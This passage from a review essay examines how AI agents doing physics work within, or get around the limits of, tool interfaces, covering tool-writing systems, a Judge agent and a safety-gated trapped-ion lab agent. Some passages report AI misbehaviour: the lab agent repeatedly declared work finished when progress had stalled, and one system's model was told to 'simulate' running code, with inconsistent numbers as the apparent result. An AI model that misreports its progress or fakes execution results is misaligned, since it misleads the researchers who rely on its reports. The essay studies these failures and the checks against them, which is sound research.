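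| World | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro, with strategy | Gemini 3 Flash | 3 Flash, with strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary physics | 1.93 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Direction-dependent inertia (κ = 20) | 13.41 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Gravity as 1/r | 11.40 | 1.22 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Gravity with a ripple | 15.67 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Predictions were generally worse in the altered worlds, but they were poor even under ordinary physics. If the objects were spread evenly through the box, always guessing its centre would give an error of about 0.2 to 0.3, so even the best result is no better than that. These errors are therefore weak evidence of whether a model recognised the altered law.

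Two other results are more informative. When Jain and colleagues asked for the law itself, the agents usually gave a wrong formula, and the only altered law they identified was 1/r gravity. In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Pro knew the form of the law and only had to estimate κ. Its estimates were accurate when κ was zero, as in ordinary physics, but consistently too low otherwise. Jain and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards standard physics, but κ also has little effect when accelerations are small, so the measurements may have contained little evidence of it. The prompt included an instruction not to assume real-world laws, but it also described the forces as gravitational and gave a value for the gravitational constant. These are old models, and newer ones may do better.

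Strict unit rules could have made this test harder. The gravitational constant G normally has dimensions (−1, 3, −2), so Gm₁m₂/r² is a force but Gm₁m₂/r is an energy. A search constrained to G's normal units would reject the one altered law that the agents identified. The law with a ripple also needs a new constant, the ripple's wavelength, just as Planck's formula needs h.

### Signs of a gap

A structured residual, meaning a pattern in the difference between a model and the data, is often the clearest sign that the interface lacks the needed physics. If the Rayleigh–Jeans formula were right, dividing the measured energy by ν²kT/c³ would give the same C everywhere, apart from random error. Instead, C falls from about 24 to below 1 as x = hν/kT rises from 0.1 to 5. When C is plotted against ν/T, measurements at all temperatures lie on the same curve, which suggests a missing constant that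 turns ν/T into a pure number. C reaches 58% of its low-frequency value where ν/T equals k/h, or about 2.1 × 10¹⁰ hertz per kelvin, and this gives h because k is known.

Repeated refusals are another sign, especially if they share a pattern. A single rejected call is usually the agent's mistake, but many rejections for the same reason may mean that the rule is too narrow. In the ozone data, the low readings were concentrated over Antarctica while values elsewhere were normal, which made a general instrument fault less likely. An interface can reveal such patterns only if it records what it refused and why.

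A disagreement between two methods that is larger than their expected error can also reveal a gap. For this reason, Menzo and colleagues recommend comparing Diagrammatica's rough estimates with its exact results. The comparison would not work for the Higgs decay, because the exact calculation leaves g unknown.

Frequent use of free-form code may point to missing operations as well. If agents keep writing the same calculation in Python, it probably belongs in the toolkit. A rise in Python calls alone is weak evidence of a missing operation, because newer models write more code in general. *El Agente Forjador* (2026) describes agents that create missing tools when they need them.

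All of these signs have more ordinary explanations, such as a faulty instrument or a badly written request. Silent substitution may produce none of these signs, because the software accepts the call and the user may have nothing to compare the answer with.

### Why established physics does not remove the problem

A defender of strict interfaces could reply that most modelling applies established physics. Few users are looking for a new fundamental constant, and a simulation that creates energy from nothing almost certainly contains an error. This is a good argument for enforcing well-tested laws. For instance, it would be a mistake to treat the invalid material laws that language models wrote in the experiment described earlier as possible discoveries.

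The argument is weaker for coverage gaps, because an interface can also lack established physics, such as the Higgs boson's decay into two photons, which physicists first calculated in the 1970s. The analysis language HepScript could not express the methods of a tenth of the published papers chosen for its evaluation. The evaluation covered only one language and a small sample of papers, but it suggests that gaps occur in ordinary research.

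The reply is also much stronger for some constraints than for others. Conservation of energy has held in every test in the situations where these programs apply it, so rejecting a violation is reasonable. NASA's limit of 180 Dobson units only summarised earlier measurements, and it became unreliable when the atmosphere changed. A limit of that kind should produce a warning and leave the data intact.

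## Ways to widen the interface and keep the checks

When the tools lack an operation, a developer can add it, but this only helps later users. An agent that finds the gap mid-task needs another way to continue. Designers have let agents write code for whatever the tools don't cover, given them reference notes when they need them, let them build new tools as they work, and let them write anything while software checks the result. Each approach makes a different person or program responsible for checking the physics.

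### Tools for recurring steps, free code for the rest

HEPTAPOD, the particle-physics toolkit described earlier, provides tools for recurring, standardised operations and lets the agent write Python for the rest. Under Menzo and colleagues' criteria, a standard plot that appears in many papers should be a tool, and the agent should write its own code for a step that only one analysis needs.

The choice between a validated tool and free code depends largely on how often someone has to check the physics. Suppose that validating a tool takes V hours, checking newly written code takes c hours per run, and checking a tool call takes k hours. The tool saves time after V/(c − k) runs. If V = 40, c = 2 and k = 0.1, that is about 21 runs. Calculations that researchers need only once or twice therefore stay in free code, as is often the case at first with unfamiliar physics. The mixed design makes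 up for the lack of built-in checks in free code only if someone spends the c hours on each run.

In their survey of particle-physics agents, Menzo and colleagues propose turning the code for a method into a versioned scientific operation once the method is established. Each operation would have a fixed implementation, a fixed interface and fixed versions of any external software, so that other researchers could reuse and cite it. If someone later found a mistake in one version, researchers could check the records to see which results had used it.

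Menzo and colleagues recommend free code while a method is still changing, so promotion cannot help the first people to use a new method. As the collection grows, tool descriptions also take up more space in the model's input, and similar tools are easy to confuse. They therefore suggest that researchers select a small set of tools, called a loadout, for each task. Menzo and colleagues have not measured how much promotion or loadouts improve results.

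They also expect the purpose of tools to change as models improve. Weak models need tools to do a calculation at all, whereas strong models may need them mainly so that people can follow what the agent did.

### Knowledge supplied at the moment of a decision

An alternative to restricting the agent is to give it a short note on the relevant convention when it has to make a choice. For example, an agent calculating a particle's decay could be reminded that the sum over an antiparticle's spins contains −m.

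In their paper on Diagrammatica, Menzo and colleagues argue that the timing matters as much as the content. They divide an agent's uncertainty into three parts:

- uncertainty about what to compute, which falls as the agent receives more information about the task;
- uncertainty from the length of the input, which rises because the model finds it harder to locate and use the right passage;
- uncertainty in carrying out the calculation, which stays roughly constant however much documentation the agent has.

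Loading a whole manual at the start therefore does little for the third part and makes the second worse. A note of about 200 tokens, supplied when the agent has to choose a sign, helps with that choice. But the agent can still ignore or misapply the note, so this only makes errors less likely.

Notes would have to cut the error rate for free-form code from 5% to about 1.4% per choice to make it as likely to be error-free as a diagram specification with four fields and a 5% error rate per field. The specification's chance of having no error is 0.81. The earlier estimate for code with 15 independent choices was 0.46, which would rise to 0.86 if notes cut the error rate to 1%. However, notes could also help with the specification, whose chance of having no error would be 0.96 at 1% per field.

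Nobody has measured the effect of such notes on these calculations. Diagrammatica includes a library of them, but its published demonstrations are single sessions in which the agent also had the tools. In the carbon dioxide storage tests described earlier, documentation and examples made every input structurally valid, but not every simulation passed the full checks. This suggests that written knowledge corrects the form of an input more reliably than its physics.

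A developer can also turn a written rule into a program. *Rules to Tools* (2026) packages scientific requirements as checks that a coding agent can run on its own work. In tests on four scientific computing benchmarks, the gains depended on the task.

Menzo and colleagues suggest letting an agent explore freely and then confirm its results with exact tools. This works only if a tool can check the result. An agent that derived the Higgs boson's decay into two photons from notes could not confirm it with Diagrammatica, which cannot do exact loop calculations.

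### Tools written during the task

Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Tools*, present Test-Time Tool Evolution, a system that writes missing tools while it solves a problem. One of their examples asks for the molar mass of a gas with a density of 1.23 kg/m³ at 330 kelvin and 20 kilopascals. The system works in five steps:

1. **Decompose.** A language model splits the problem into smaller calculations. Here it has to convert the density, convert the pressure, find the volume of one mole and multiply that volume by the density.
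2. **Retrieve.** Software compares the description of each calculation with the descriptions of existing tools and reuses a tool if the match is close enough. It finds tools for every calculation except the molar volume.
3. **Synthesise.** The language model writes a Python function for the missing calculation, V = RT/p.
4. **Verify.** The system checks the function's syntax, whether it runs, and whether it meets the requirements of the field. It does not keep a function that fails, and usually falls back on direct reasoning or one-off code.
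5. **Register.** The system splits the new tool into small reusable functions and adds those that are not too similar to existing ones. Once the library exceeds 500 tools, it removes the ones it rarely uses.

The answer of 169 grams per mole is correct. The table shows the share of correct answers on three sets of science problems, with GPT-3.5-turbo as the language model.

| Method | SciBench | SciEval | SciEvo |
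|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning in words | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| One-off code | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Best competing tool system | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Test-Time Tool Evolution | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

Lu and colleagues also started the system with a library of materials science tools and tested it on problems from other fields. In chemistry, accuracy was 53.5% without tools, 56.1% with the materials library, and 59.5% when the system could also write new tools. In physics, the figures were 53.5%, 58.5% and 61.8%. Some tools therefore helped in other fields, and letting the system write new ones added about three percentage points in each.

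The SciEvo result is the weakest evidence in the table, because Lu and colleagues used their own method to build its library of 925 tools. They kept only tools that had helped to reach a known correct answer. The gain over using no tools is also uncertain. In a separate comparison in the same paper, GPT-3.5-turbo without tools was 50% to 55% accurate on SciEvo's four subjects, compared with 33% in the table. Against that higher baseline, the gain is about nine percentage points instead of 29. GPT-3.5-turbo is also very old, and current models can solve many such problems without help.

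A larger tool library sometimes lowered accuracy. When GPT-4o solved chemistry problems with this method, its accuracy fell from 63.8% with 100 tools to 59.4% with 250 and 57.8% with 500. Lu and colleagues suggest that similar tools crowded out the right one. The pattern varied with the model and subject, but it supports giving an agent a small set of tools.

#### Who verifies a new tool

A correct answer is only weak evidence that a tool is sound. The new molar-volume function assumes an ideal gas and puts no limits on pressure or temperature. That assumption is reasonable at 20 kilopascals, but for the compressed carbon dioxide in the earlier example, the function would return a volume almost three times too large. Once the function is in the library, the system could retrieve it for a later problem under those conditions, because it matches descriptions and does not compare domains of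 validity.

The published steps of this example also contain an error. At 20 kilopascals and 330 kelvin, the function returns 137 litres per mole, but the listed value is 13.738. Multiplying 13.738 by the density gives a molar mass of 16.9, but the next line has 169.0. This may be a misprint, or the number may have come from the language model. Lu and colleagues describe a component that executes the tools, but in their published prompt they tell the model to "simulate" running the code. A check of the final answer would not reveal the problem.

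A second example shows what happens when the answer key is wrong. A current of 8.46 amperes plates a tray with silver for eight hours, or 28,800 seconds. Each silver ion needs one electron, so the mass is the number of moles of electrons multiplied by silver's molar mass:

m = (8.46 × 28,800/96,485) × 107.87 ≈ 272 grams

Lu and colleagues list 33.98 grams as the correct answer, which is about what the current would deposit in one hour. They call their system's answer of 31.6 grams highly precise. They mark 285.6 grams, from a version that did not split up the problem, as wrong, although it is within 5% of the true value. A system that keeps tools that reproduce an answer key also keeps tools that share the key's mistakes.

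When the physics is new, there are no known answers to check results against. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes a related point about code in general: passing a test shows that a program behaves as the test requires, but research also needs evidence for the scientific claim.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a partial solution in which agents commission the tools they lack. The request can include a test in which the new tool must recover a known signal from synthetic data. Such a test doesn't require knowing what the real data contain, but someone must be able to simulate the signal. If the simulation leaves out an unknown physical effect, the test cannot show whether the tool handles it.

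The pipeline also limits the damage from a bad tool. Agents can use new code in an analysis only after it has passed all checks and entered the toolkit as a single recorded change, which people can reverse in one step. An agent that cannot make its tool work can declare a failure. The prompts state that this carries no penalty, which should make the agent less likely to submit code that merely passes the tests.

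Other systems rely more on language models for these checks. *El Agente Forjador*, which writes tools for quantum simulation, requires tests before a tool joins the shared library. It uses prompts to enforce several design rules, and a language model rejects proposals for scripts that nobody is likely to reuse. A reviewing model can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the tool, so its approval is weaker evidence than an independent test. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a benchmark of agents that write their own tools, includes fragile, duplicate and trivial examples among the tools it collected.

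#### Systems that define their own concepts

A new tool usually combines quantities physicists already know, whereas the earlier black-body example needed a new constant. *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adds such quantities itself. It starts with basic observations such as positions, lengths and times, but no concept of mass, force or energy.

AI-Newton can define mass by hanging a ball from a fixed spring and recording how far the spring stretches. It stores the measurement procedure as part of the definition, so it can find the mass of any other ball in the same way. It can also define mass from how fast a ball oscillates on a spring. When the two definitions give equal values, it keeps only one.

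AI-Newton also extends laws that stop working. In elastic collisions between balls, it finds that the total kinetic energy stays constant. The total changes when a spring is involved, so AI-Newton searches for a simple term that makes it constant again, and finds the energy stored in the spring. Adding similar terms for gravity gives a general law of energy conservation.

Fang and colleagues tested AI-Newton on 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes, adding random measurement errors. Over ten runs, it found an average of about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law and energy conservation. Nobody has to know a law in advance to check it, because AI-Newton tests whether each proposed general law holds in several experiments, within the measurement error.

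AI-Newton still has a fixed interface at a lower level. People chose the types of object and the experiments, and the permitted operations are algebra and differentiation. These operations don't include an exponential function, but they can still describe the factor f = 1/(eˣ − 1) in Planck's formula, because it satisfies f′ = −f − f², which needs only algebra and a derivative. Fang and colleagues tested the system only on classical mechanics, so it is unclear whether it could find such a law. In a real laboratory, someone would also have to design and perform an experiment that reveals the missing quantity.

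### Free code with checks on the result

A designer can let the agent write its own program, instead of restricting or approving tools, and then test whether the program and its output make sense. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes such a system with three agents.

The first agent turns a request into a written specification with six parts: the region to simulate, the equations, the boundary conditions, the starting state, the quantity to report and the acceptable error. The second agent, called the Judge, examines this specification before any code runs. Among other things, it checks that units match, that the problem has a unique and stable solution, and that the numerical method will approach that solution as the resolution increases. The third agent writes and runs the program. The Judge then checks the output, for example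 that mass is conserved and the values are physically possible. If the Judge rejects a plan, the system can redesign it up to three times.

Yang tested the system on 134 cases: 12 problems used to develop the checks, 72 from outside scientists, and 50 inputs designed to expose weaknesses. Without the Judge, 56 cases (42%) failed silently. Checks before the run reduced this to eight, and checks on the output reduced it to two (1.5%).

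The 72 outside tasks are better evidence because they were not used to develop the checks or designed to cause failures. Twelve scientists each submitted six problems they had already solved. The system answered 64 correctly (89%), compared with 53% without the Judge. Of the other eight, it correctly rejected three because they had no well-defined solution, rejected two because the request was ambiguous, ran out of memory on two, and answered one incorrectly.

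Yang, the paper's only author, works for the company that develops the system and acknowledges this as a significant conflict of interest. An independent coordinator managed the outside tasks, and three researchers at other institutions repeated the 12 development problems. No one independent of the company has yet published a replication of the main result.

#### Why failures remain near bifurcations

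Both remaining silent failures occurred near a bifurcation, a point where a small change in conditions creates or removes possible solutions. A column under a growing load is one example. It stays straight until the load P reaches a critical value P_c, then buckles to one side. In simplified units, its sideways displacement x satisfies

x³ = (P − P_c)x

Below P_c, the only solution is x = 0. Above P_c, x = 0 is still a solution, but the straight column is unstable, and there are two more solutions, x = ±√(P − P_c), where the column has buckled. All three satisfy the equation exactly, so checking that the output solves the equation cannot show which one a real column would follow.

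Error estimates also fail near the critical load P_c. A small error in the load P causes an error about 1/(2√(P − P_c)) times as large in the displacement. This factor is 5 when the load is 0.01 above P_c and 50 when it is 0.0001 above, and it grows without limit as P approaches P_c. Yang proposes following the solution as the load changes, or repeating the calculation with small disturbances, but has not implemented either.

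#### Errors in the specification

The Judge's error estimate applies only if the specification describes the right problem, and a language model writes the specification. Of 20 inputs designed to cause mistakes at this stage, four led to the wrong equations. The paper says in one place that the Judge caught all four, and in another that its detection rate was 75%. Other mistakes may be harder to find, such as the wrongly insulated plate in the earlier MOOSE example, which could pass because its units match, energy is conserved and the solution is stable.

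Checks on results can reveal some gaps that checks on inputs miss. For example, a test that total energy is finite would reject the Rayleigh–Jeans formula, even if the developer did not know about Planck's constant.

### An agent that writes laboratory experiments

With real equipment, some checks have to come before the experiment, because a bad command can cause damage. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) let an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 write its own experiments for a laboratory that traps charged atoms and molecules. Most earlier agents for quantum hardware chose from routines written by people.

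Software first screens each script for forbidden commands, then runs it on simulated devices and records every operation it would perform. It compares the voltages, frequencies and other settings with limits that the laboratory's staff set for each device. If everything is within the limits, it issues a permission that works once and only for that exact script. If the script uses a device with no listed limits, a person decides. In one test, the system approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts, so its limits did not block ordinary work.

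The agent built five calibration procedures, including cooling the ions with lasers and measuring how long an ion stays in a quantum superposition. The staff supplied equipment details at the start, and the agent needed further advice on only one procedure.

The agent needed more help with magnetic noise from the 60-hertz mains supply, which disturbed the superposition. It tried to cancel the noise with an opposing magnetic field, adjusting the strength and timing of the whole waveform. Progress stalled because the equipment shifted each frequency in the noise by a different amount, but the agent repeatedly declared the work finished. With guidance from the staff, it corrected each frequency separately, and the signal lasted about 1.5 milliseconds, up from about 0.18.

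When Wang and colleagues later asked the same model the relevant questions in isolation, it answered correctly. They suggest that the long record of earlier attempts kept it focused on the wrong approach, though their evidence comes from a single project. The agent already had the knowledge and freedom to write the better method, so a wider interface alone would not have helped.

The checks protect the equipment but do not test whether an experiment makes physical sense. Wang and colleagues write that a script can "satisfy every bound and still run a meaningless sequence". They rely on the agent to notice such mistakes from its measurements, and on people to catch the ones it misses.

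The need to check code also limits which experiments the software accepts. During the simulated run, the light detector always reports zero photons, so the software checks only one path through the script. If later operations depend on a measurement, the real experiment could take a different path. With 20 such measurements and two outcomes each, there are 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. The software therefore rejects scripts when it detects this kind of dependence, which excludes experiments that respond to measurements while they run.

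### Who bears the burden of checking

The approaches differ most in who has to establish that the physics is right, and how often.

| Approach | Who checks the physics | How often | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools plus free code | The developer checks tools, and the user checks code | Once per tool version, and on every run for code | Users may not check the code |
| Knowledge supplied on demand | An expert checks the notes, and the user checks the work | Once per note, and on every run for the work | The agent may misapply a correct note |
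| Tools written during the task | Whoever supplies the known answers or synthetic data | Once per new tool | Later problems may use the tool outside its domain of validity |
| Free code with checks on the result | Software, using rules and a specification that someone must get right | On every run | A correct solution to the wrong problem can pass |

The trapped-ion system automates only the equipment checks, so its users still have to check the physics as they would with free code.

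The approaches could work together, for example, to calculate the Higgs boson's decay into two photons. An agent could use notes on conventions to write the missing loop calculation in Python. Software could then check that the decay rate is positive and has the right units, and that the top quark's contribution approaches the known constant as its assumed mass becomes very large. If the result also matched the published value, a physicist could review the code once and promote it to a versioned operation with a stated domain of validity.

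A decay that nobody has calculated has no published value to compare with. A physicist could still check the formula's units, sign and limiting cases, but many wrong formulas can pass all three checks, so the physicist would have to derive the result independently or wait for a measurement.
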